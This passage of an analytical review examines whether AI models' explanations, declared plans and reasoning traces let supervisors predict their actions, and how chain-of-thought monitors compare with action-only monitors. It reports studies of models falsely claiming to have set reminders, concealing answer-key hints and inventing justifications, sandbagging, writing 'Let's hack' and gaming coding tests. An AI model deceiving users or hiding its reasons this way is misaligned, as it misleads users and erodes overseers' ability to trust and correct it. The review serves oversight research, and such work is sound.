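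Both models sacrificed the men each time, so a preference for sparing women would have predicted their choices better than the principle of inaction did. But each model answered each version only once, and ruling out chance would require repeated runs.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors forecast wrongly after reading it. This happened in 6% to 15% of the pairs for the ten models they list. The count doesn't fully support the label, because some of those predictors may have been wrong before they read the explanation. Counting the forecasts that changed from right to wrong would measure how often an explanation misled a predictor.

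The five predictors were wrong in 17.9% of their forecasts about GPT-5.2 on average. Pairs that all five got wrong account for 7.7 of those percentage points, or 43% of the errors. Agreement among five readers about what an explanation implies is therefore weak evidence that the model will act accordingly.

An explanation can also omit something that affected the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year, mainly because of her job. It changed its answer when the woman was Black and divorced. Its explanation for the first answer had discussed women's lower pay but not race or marital status.

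The wider results do not show a general pattern of hidden bias, although this case looks like an example of it. In the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make shared errors more likely. The largest effects came from features directly relevant to the task. In the breast cancer questions, for example, shared errors were 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use such features.

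The scoring also doesn't account for honest admissions of uncertainty. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because the format required an answer. To check this claim, a researcher would have to ask the question many times and see whether the choices varied.

### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table gives the NSG for the top three models in each family. The last column is the NSG with explanations from other families divided by the NSG with the models' own explanations.

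| Model family | Own explanations | Outsiders' explanations | Share of the gain that outsiders matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations were better predictors than an outsider's. The differences were statistically significant but small, at roughly half a percentage point of accuracy for Gemma 3 and just over one point for GPT-5. Most of the benefit of having an explanation came from things an outsider's explanation also provided, perhaps including reassurance that the first answer would hold if the facts changed slightly.

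Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, which an outsider can miss. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the saleswoman would leave, but Claude emphasised that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. When the question gave her a higher degree and longer service, Claude still predicted that she would leave, while GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors forecast each model's new answer correctly from that model's own explanation but wrongly from the other's.

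Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves, and that their explanations contain information that nobody could derive from their inputs and outputs. Summaries of reasoning traces that outsiders have not seen cannot fully explain the result, because the Gemma models produce no such traces and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also kept advantages of 3.4 and 8.9 points with reasoning switched off.

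A bigger weakness in the inference is that the outsiders were explaining their own answers and had no information about the model whose explanation they replaced. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation carries information about the particular model that wrote it, but this does not require introspection. A model that gives great weight to length of service when predicting may also mention it when asked what matters, without consulting any record of how it reached its answer.

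Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that could be checked in a second session. For instance, they had a model edit a job applicant's CV so that the model would accept the applicant, then submitted the edited CV in a new session to see whether it did. Whether the explanations passed depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. They note that a model could pass without any knowledge of itself if it imitated people well enough both when deciding and when explaining.

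A better test of privileged knowledge would give the outsider several hundred of the model's other decisions and ask it to explain how the model decides. If the outsider's explanations then worked as well as the model's own, the information would have been available from the model's behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has built a system called CHIVE that could help with this comparison. In CHIVE, an agent edits a prompt, measures the effect of each edit over 30 responses, and summarises the experiments in an explanation. Anthropic also judges explanations by whether they help predict responses to related inputs.

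The answer matters to a supervisor even if she has no interest in machine introspection. If a long record of a model's decisions can replace its reports about itself, she needs its explanations mainly when the model is new or she has seen little of its behaviour.

### Whether people can use them

Older experiments give less reason to think that explanations help human readers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

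When people inferred a model's later answers from its explanations, they were right about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Convincing explanations were no more useful for this than unconvincing ones. The correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the accuracy of people's inferences was only 0.012, whereas different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to please human raters might not make their explanations more useful for prediction. Their study had no baseline without explanations, so it did not measure how much the explanations added.

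Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, provided that baseline by asking 28 volunteers to forecast GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. The display in the kitchen game similarly raised trust without raising the score.

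The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted GPT-4's answers well when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, such as a rule about who qualifies for free school lunches. They did badly when they relied on a plausible detail that did not determine the answer. For example, one volunteer saw that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

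In the same study, language models acting as judges benefited far more from the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, since the judges could decline to guess. The model judge agreed with the human forecasts only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns in its subtitle that "LLM simulators can bypass explanations".

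Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so their results apply most directly to automated supervision. People might gain more from the newer models' explanations than Hong and Roth's volunteers did from GPT-4's, but forecasts made by language models can't establish that.

### From yes-or-no questions to long tasks

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions, each with many alternatives, so forecasting its next command is harder than forecasting a yes or no. That leaves more room for an explanation to help. But an observer with an action log has seen far more behaviour than Mayne and colleagues' predictors, which were given one decision. An observer who had seen a model's choices in 50 driving dilemmas might have noticed, without reading any explanation, that it tended to spare women. The reported gains could therefore understate or overstate how much explanations would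 help predict a coding agent's actions.

Similar situations are also harder to find among software projects, which rarely differ in only two features, as the employees that Mayne and colleagues looked up did. Even within the tables, explanations became less useful as the paired questions differed more. In a small extension to written questions about social stereotypes, where a language model generated the variants, the NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

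Open-ended output is also hard to score, because an observer who correctly expects an agent to add a test will rarely guess the test's exact wording. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the observer the real output among several false ones. For a coding agent, a researcher could pause the log, offer the real next action alongside three plausible alternatives, and compare the observer's choices with and without the agent's latest explanation. The observer should have the full log up to that point in both conditions.

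The models in these experiments had no obvious reason to hide how they decided. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would remain useful if a model had something to conceal. Even if explanations still improved predictions on average, this would be little reassurance, because a supervisor may care most about the few times an agent does something harmful and explains it plausibly.

An agent's statements can also influence its later actions. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the models answered the second question without seeing what they had written about the first. A coding agent, however, normally keeps its earlier messages in view, so it may follow a plan partly because it has written one down.

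## Plans that agents declare before they act

For a supervisor, the value of a declared plan depends on how well it lets her foresee what the agent will do.

A coding agent might plan to read the specification, correct the code and run the tests. It may never open the specification, which is a gap between the plan and its execution. It may write "I will now run the tests" and edit another file instead, which is a gap between a stated decision and the next action. Or it may conclude from the specification that the test is right and the code is wrong, yet decide to change the test. This is a gap between reasoning and decision, even if the agent carries out the decision exactly. Researchers have measured these gaps separately, with very different results.

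### Whether agents carry out their plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to choose one of four planning modes before starting a task. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. In sequential planning, the agent revises the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, each with its own steps. In search, the agent tries several plans and keeps the best result.

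In the main test, each model had its plan in the prompt, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. A rule-based program then matched the planned steps to the agent's actions. A run passed if every step the program could score appeared in the declared order, regardless of how many other actions came in between. For example, an agent that planned to take a mug from a countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine would pass even if it visited a second countertop on the way. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

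| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. The WebArena figures are also higher in the paper's text than in its table.

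Agents kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. A constant 77% chance of keeping each step would produce a similar decline, to about 31%, 18% and 10%, so the model may not be losing track of long plans. The plan could then be a fair guide to each step even though Qwen usually did not keep the whole plan. On ALFWorld, the decline was much steeper than this calculation would predict, so length probably added some difficulty there.

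Agents followed hierarchical plans least often in most comparisons. Gemma followed 49.4% of its sequential plans on ALFWorld but only 0.8% of its hierarchical ones, although the hierarchical plans were more than twice as long.

The pass rates roughly indicate whether an agent kept to its declared mode. A sequential plan is supposed to change as results come in, so an agent that revises its steps is following its declared mode but may still fail the check. The check is even less suited to search plans. One search plan allowed for a tomato being in the fridge or on the countertop, and the agent would only need to take it from one of them. Oota and colleagues warn that the results for search plans are not directly comparable with the others.

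People also found it difficult to judge whether an agent had kept its plan. Two annotators who reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each annotator about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues take this as support for the program, but it also suggests that the meaning of "keeping the plan" is not very clear when a run is long.

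### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built software that made the agent work in a particular mode, for instance by giving it the subgoals of a hierarchical plan one at a time. The next table shows how often DeepSeek completed its tasks.

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% |
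| Software enforces the mode the model declared | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Software enforces the best single mode on every task | 91.8% (search) | 44.2% (hierarchical) |

The paper's main gains, from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44%, come from the last row, in which the model's own choice of mode played no part. Search tried about three plans per task on ALFWorld, so some of the gain there came from repeated attempts. But three attempts without plans, with the same judge picking the best, reached only 52.6%.

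The model's choice of mode carried little information about the task. When Oota and colleagues compared the declared modes with a random reassignment of the same modes, the declared ones did no better than chance would allow. On ALFWorld, the quality of a plan, as rated by another model, also correlated only weakly with success on the task, never more strongly than 0.18.

An observer can learn the order of the steps from an enforced plan, because the software uses the plan to determine what the agent does next, but she can't learn how far the agent will get. DeepSeek's enforced hierarchical plans for SWE-bench averaged 13.7 steps, of which it completed two within its budget.

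None of these comparisons measures how much information a plan adds. Anyone who knows that the task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine can guess that the agent will go to the sink first, so even a plan the agent follows perfectly may be partly redundant. Measuring what the plan adds would require comparing forecasts of the agent's actions made with and without it, as in Mayne and colleagues' study of explanations.

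### Promises that an agent cannot keep

The planned steps in these experiments were meant to be possible, as were the promises that Cicero broke when its plans changed. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that nothing in an agent's tools or software can carry out. For example, if a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it says "I'll remind you at 9 am", the promise is defective as soon as it is made, because the chatbot will not be running at nine.

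Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a promise may be empty. The agent may lack the necessary tool, for example if it offers to email a summary without access to email. It may not be running at the promised time. Or it may promise that someone else will act, such as a colleague who will call back, when it has no way to pass on the request. An observer can identify all three from the reply and the agent's configuration, without waiting to see what happens.

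Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar tasks. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they failed in 45.9% of their replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%.

The exact rate is uncertain because a language model helped to label the replies and sometimes mistook a refusal or a question for a promise. Allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5% or more. The rate also depends on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote just over half of them from templates, and these produced failures about twice as often as requests adapted from voice-assistant commands (51.7% and 26.2%). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies, but it was also the model used for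 labelling.

When a chatbot with no scheduler promises to send a reminder, the reminder has no chance of arriving. An observer who knows this learns nothing from the promise about whether the reminder will arrive, but a user who doesn't know it may rely on the promise and miss her appointment.

If the agent has a scheduler, the action log shows whether the agent used it. Tang and colleagues excluded replies that were really asking for details, such as what time to send the reminder, and found that 7.6% of the remaining promises that needed a scheduling call did not have one. They checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, not that it had entered the right time, so some of the other reminders could also have been set incorrectly.

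Telling the models what they could and couldn't do between messages reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions to call the tool or admit that they could not help removed most failures when the models had no tools. When they had a scheduler, the stricter instructions reduced failures by only 4.4 percentage points and made the models more likely to refuse requests for reminders they could have set.

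A third remedy had the model rewrite any reply that the automated checker flagged. This cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where it caused few extra refusals. But rewriting changes only the words, so when it replaces a false promise with an honest statement that the agent has set no reminder, the user still has to set one.

### Stated decisions and the next action

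An agent that often abandons its plan might still do what it says it is about to do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. The models wrote their reasoning, then a line with their decision (fold, check, call or raise), and finally the action in a format the game software could read.

Wang compared two programs for identifying the decision. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the line marked as the decision.

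| Model | Mismatch, free-text search | Mismatch, marked decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

The higher figures came from errors in the search. If a model writes "I should raise here, although with a weaker hand it would be best to call", and then raises, the program records the last phrase as a decision to call and counts a mismatch that did not occur. It also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's replies and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

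The two Haiku figures probably come from different sets of hands, because the margin of error on the 0.7% implies about 1,900 decisions, roughly ten times as many as for the 26.4%. Using different sets is unlikely to explain the difference between the figures, since Flash-Lite's figures are consistent with a single set and show the same drop. Wang's criticism applies to this way of extracting decisions and does not overturn studies that test explanations by other means, such as planting a misleading clue in the question.

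The low mismatch rates show that these models reliably carried out a decision they had just written. They provide little evidence about plans, because the marked line came immediately before the action in the same reply. A supervisor who reads that line can predict the action almost perfectly but has hardly any time to use the prediction.

### Decisions that do not follow from the reasoning

Wang found larger discrepancies between the reasoning and the decision. To measure them, he had the models write down their equity, the pot odds and a rule before deciding. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call, so a player who must pay 10 to call when the pot is 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call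 otherwise.

In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly restated the rule, under which it should have raised, but decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". It then called, so checking the decision against the action would have found nothing wrong.

Haiku misapplied its own rule this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%). These made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify. The others came from poor estimates of equity or were close calls. In all but one of the 218, Haiku was more cautious than the rule required, whereas bad arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. An observer who had noticed this tendency could correct for it.

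In a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand, reduced these misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of decisions without this instruction.

Haiku's remark about marginal strength makes it less clear that its reasoning was unfaithful. Its reply contained a calculation that favoured raising and a verbal argument for calling, and Haiku followed the latter. A reader who used only the numbers would have predicted wrongly, but the whole reply gave a fair indication of what Haiku would do.

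*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker conflict. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. The researchers asked the question separately from the original decision, so the model may not have used this knowledge when it moved. They also selected the three cases from its failures, so the cases show that the conflict can happen but not how often.

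Their broader measure, the belief-action gap, doesn't use the model's statements at all. They estimated from the model's internal activity where it placed itself on the grid, and from its past moves how much it valued each position. The gap for an action a is

R = max E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

where g(s, a) is the estimated value of the position that a leads to from state s. E averages over the states the model might believe it is in, and the maximum is over all four possible moves a′. R is zero if the model makes the best move given its estimated beliefs. On average it fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning seemed to bring the moves closer to the beliefs. The comparison is tentative, however. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two stages, and even after reasoning the fitted values predicted only 45% of moves in new positions.

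Another of their tests comes closer to measuring added information. At points in the reasoning where the model favoured a good move, they tried to predict whether it would switch to a bad one within the next three sentences. They started with a predictor based on the model's behaviour, then added the model's answers to questions about the grid. The predictor's score rose from 0.273 to 0.334 on a scale where 1 is perfect (95% interval for the gain, 0.014 to 0.123). The answers added some information beyond the behaviour, but the predictor remained weak.

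Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly settled on a move, the forced choice had stabilised earlier, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) before that statement. An observer who waits for the model to announce its decision therefore learns of it well after the model has begun to favour that move consistently.

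### Testing whether a stated intention drives behaviour

A statement can predict an action without causing it. A driving model might write "slow down" and brake because the same camera image prompted both. An observer who only wants to predict the braking could rely on the statement, but correcting the statement would not make the car safer. To test whether the statement affects the action, a researcher has to change the statement while keeping the situation the same.

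In Okcu and colleagues' grid, changing the model's written reasoning often changed its move. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had put less than 70% probability on the move it would otherwise have made, it switched to the suggested one every time. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases overall. The model had to choose immediately after the added sentence, so it had no chance to reconsider.

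*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and write a short piece of reasoning before producing movements. In one scene, a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow, wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight on was green, and continued through the turn. The researchers kept the images the same but replaced this text with a statement that the car should stop because the arrow was yellow. The model then planned to slow down, and the average error in its planned path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

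To influence a driving model's reasoning in many scenes, Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to predict, as the driving model wrote its reasoning, whether it was heading for a mistake. When the second model predicted a mistake, their software favoured words more likely to lead to correct reasoning, without changing the driving model. The share of reasoning that an AI judge rated correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

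They then ran simulated drives on 300 difficult road scenes. Statements about braking increased from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed in the second after such statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. The total grew by a factor of 2.9, somewhat more than the factor of 2.2 expected from the larger number of statements alone. But both totals average less than half a centimetre per second per statement. Unless the paper combined the figures in some other way, the average braking statement was followed by almost no braking.

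The collision rate is better evidence that changing the text affected the driving. In the difficult scenes, it fell from 15.3% (46 collisions) to 10.7% (32). Karnik and colleagues chose these scenes because the unmodified model strayed far from the correct path in them, so a second attempt might have gone better anyway. However, another method, which generated four pieces of reasoning and used the best, left the collision rate unchanged. Across all 888 scenes, the fall from 16.2% to 15.3% was not statistically significant.

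The same approach gave a very different result for DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. When its reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. When the gripper did move, an observer would therefore have predicted its direction more accurately by assuming the opposite of the stated intention. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because a gripper that is already closed doesn't need to close again.

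Karnik and colleagues also replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in the same 100 tasks.

| Reasoning given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86 |
| Corrected | 89 |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

None of the differences from the model's own reasoning was statistically significant. Replacing the text did change about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, but these changes were not clearly related to the content of the text. Removing the text had a similar effect to correcting it.

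The braking results would be more convincing with the same controls. A researcher could test Alpamayo on a set of road scenes, giving it a statement that it should brake, a statement that it should keep its speed, an unrelated sentence, or nothing. If stated intentions drive its behaviour, the car should slow down more after the braking statement than in the other cases, even in scenes where it has no reason to brake.

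## Reading a model's reasoning compared with watching its actions

Supervisors more often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour than change it, which can reveal whether the text drives the model's behaviour. They usually leave the reading to a monitor, such as a second language model that flags suspicious runs for a person to review. To measure what the reasoning adds, researchers show one monitor only the monitored model's actions and outputs, show another the reasoning as well, and compare how much misbehaviour each detects.

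The comparison attracted interest in 2025, partly because models' reasoning had turned out to be surprisingly explicit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments at OpenAI and elsewhere in which misbehaving models wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. The paper suggests that monitors could catch more misbehaviour by reading this reasoning than by watching actions alone. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final result and not the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things a model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

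### What each monitor sees

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, compares three monitors, mainly on a set of tests published in 2025. All three receive the agent's instructions. One also receives only the reasoning, another only the actions and outputs, and the full-context monitor receives everything. The difference in performance between the full-context and action-only monitors shows how much the reasoning adds. The reasoning can help even if the reasoning-only monitor does worse than the action-only one, because the two may catch different cases.

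In the tests, monitors answer three types of question. In an intervention test, researchers change the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the agent works on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor identifies the steps the agent took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor judges a measurable feature of the result, such as whether code games its tests.

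A model's reasoning can add the most information when its actions have more than one plausible explanation. If a model answers B after a user suggested B, the answer alone does not show whether the model followed the suggestion or worked the problem out. Similarly, a bare answer to a maths problem does not show which theorem the model used. The reasoning adds less when a model cheats on a coding task, because the finished program often shows the cheating. If a function just returns the expected values for the two tests that the agent could see, an ideal reader needs only the code to recognise this. A real monitor might still find "Let's hack" in the reasoning easier to spot than one suspicious line in a long program.

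OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor that sees only an agent's actions can flag many highly destructive ones. Poor work is harder to judge, because an agent that deliberately does badly on an important test may give the same answers as one that cannot do better. The agent's reasoning may be the only evidence that it failed on purpose.

### Scoring the monitors

Accuracy is a poor way to compare monitors when misbehaviour is uncommon. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 100 coding tasks. A monitor given only the actions catches 8 of the 20 and wrongly flags 4 honest runs. Given the reasoning as well, it catches 16 and wrongly flags 8.

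| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs cleared | Accuracy | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees actions only | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 84% | 0.38 |
| Sees actions and reasoning | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 88% | 0.72 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 80% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20% | 0 |

With the reasoning, the monitor catches twice as many cheating runs, but its accuracy rises by only four percentage points. OpenAI uses a score called g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), which multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor flags by the share of good runs that it clears. In the example, adding the reasoning raises this score from 0.38 to 0.72. A monitor that flagged half of the runs at random would score 0.25. The score doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is, so a team that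 has to investigate every flag by hand might care more that false alarms had doubled.

OpenAI found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, access to the reasoning substantially improved the average score compared with access to actions alone. Scores also generally improved as the reasoning grew longer, since short traces more often left out evidence the monitor needed. Letting a model reason for longer may therefore make it easier to supervise, but it requires more computing. Korbak and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that monitors could also question the agent.

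Reading a model's reasoning can cause false alarms too. In one coding test, the monitor flagged some runs because the agent's reasoning described hacks that it had tried and then undone. These flags are errors if the supervisor only wants to know whether the final code cheats, but not if she wants to know whether the agent ever tried to cheat.

Scores on individual tests can also depend on very few cases. In a test of whether agents asked for confirmation before acting, an apparent difference between two models came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed. OpenAI reviewed these cases and concluded that the difference was not meaningful.

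### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares models' reasoning with the answers that users see. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of misleading hint. In one type, a professor supposedly favoured a particular option; in another, the answer supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models chose the hinted wrong option in 10,506 of about 35,000 responses. Young then searched the reasoning and the answers for words associated with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

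| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) | 9,222 (87.8%) |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) | 1,284 (12.2%) |
| Total | 3,450 (32.8%) | 7,056 (67.2%) | 10,506 |

Someone who read only the answers would find a mention of the hint in 33% of these cases. Reading the reasoning as well would raise this to 88%. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, and the answer left it out in 5,820 of those (63%). The paper's headline figure of 55.4% is those 5,820 cases as a share of all 10,506. In 11.8% of all cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

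The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Much of this variation may reflect the length of the models' answers. The models with the highest rates often answered with a single letter and no explanation, which omits the hint but doesn't give the reader a false explanation.

In one question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 recognised in its reasoning that the medical evidence supported option B. It then chose option D, as the hint suggested, and justified the choice with a biological mechanism that had not appeared in its reasoning. For a reader who saw only the answer, this justification would have been more misleading than the letter D alone.

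Where models mentioned a hint also depended on its type. Models that followed the professor said so in both their reasoning and their answer in 58.8% of cases. With the hint about unauthorised access, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 62.7% of cases. Young suggests that training on correct answers alone may teach models to write clean-looking answers that omit how they reached them, but the study did not test this.

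The keyword search misses paraphrases, as Young acknowledges. It could also overstate how often the reasoning mentions the hints, because keywords such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" may turn up by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. Running the same search on the same questions without hints would show how often these chance matches occur.

Longer reasoning was not noticeably more likely to mention the hint. The median length was 4,832 tokens when both texts mentioned it, 4,276 when only the reasoning did, and 4,348 when neither did. OpenAI compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, which may be why it found a clearer benefit from length.

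Young counted a model as influenced whenever it chose the hinted wrong option, although it might sometimes have made that mistake anyway. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for this. In some of their tests, they present the correct answer as the user's guess and compare runs with and without it. The score is

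min(F / R, 1), where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the share of runs with the guess in which the model answers correctly, and p₀ is the share in runs without it. Among the correct answers in runs with the guess, R is the minimum share due to the guess, and F is the share that the monitor attributes to it.

Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 runs with the guess and 20 of 100 without it. The guess then accounts for at least 60 of the 80 correct answers, so R is 0.75. If the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 to the guess, F is 0.6 and the score is 0.8. A monitor that attributed all 80 to the guess would score the maximum of 1, so this measure, unlike g-mean², does not penalize false alarms.

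The same correction could change the interpretation of Young's results. If a model would pick the hinted wrong option 10% of the time without the hint and 40% of the time with it, up to a quarter of its "influenced" answers may not have been caused by the hint. Some of the 11.8% of cases where the model didn't mention the hint could be among these, and in those cases it had no influence to acknowledge.

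### What a useful trace has to contain

Anwar and colleagues work out what a reasoning trace must contain before any monitor can benefit from it. As before, X is the prompt, Z the trace and Y the attribute the monitor is looking for; O is the output. A trace can improve on the prompt alone only if it carries information about the attribute that the prompt does not, meaning that I(Y;Z|X) is positive. This requires the trace to also carry information about the output that the prompt does not, meaning that I(O;Z|X) is positive.

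Information about the output is not enough, however, because it has two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The last term is the information the trace gives about the output beyond the attribute. Suppose a model writes a program that is either honest or cheating and uses either a loop or recursion, with all four combinations equally likely. If the trace covers only the choice between a loop and recursion, it provides one bit of information about the program and none about cheating. A trace can therefore contribute to the model's output without being useful to the monitor.

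If the output settles the question, an ideal monitor that can see it gains nothing from the reasoning trace, even an informative one. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to questions about the process behind an output, or about the model itself, such as whether it knows that it is in a test. On such questions, reasoning could add information even to a complete action log. Anwar and colleagues also note that a real monitor may find the same information easier to extract from reasoning than from an output. Guo and colleagues similarly argued that explanations can help people with limited attention.

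Real monitors also fail to use some of the information in a trace. Compared with an ideal reader of the trace, a monitor loses at most √(2ε) in accuracy, where ε measures how far the monitor's probabilities are from the ideal ones. The information gap and the elicitation error together set an upper limit on ε. Even an ε of 0.03 bits allows a loss of up to 20 percentage points. If the prompt alone would allow 70% accuracy and an ideal reader of the trace would reach 90%, an error of that size could cancel the entire benefit of reading the trace.

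The remedy depends on the kind of error. Developers can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning paired with the outputs that followed. They can remove the gap by using a copy of the model as the monitor, since the copy's predictions of the output will match the model's behaviour. The copy could still misjudge whether that output counts as cheating. Reducing that error takes a more capable monitor, more computing for each judgement, or better instructions.

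### Reasoning that a model needs to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a model cannot complete without written reasoning and tasks on which it merely tends to write its reasoning down.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models, pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a late layer cannot return to an earlier one unless the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the written reasoning.

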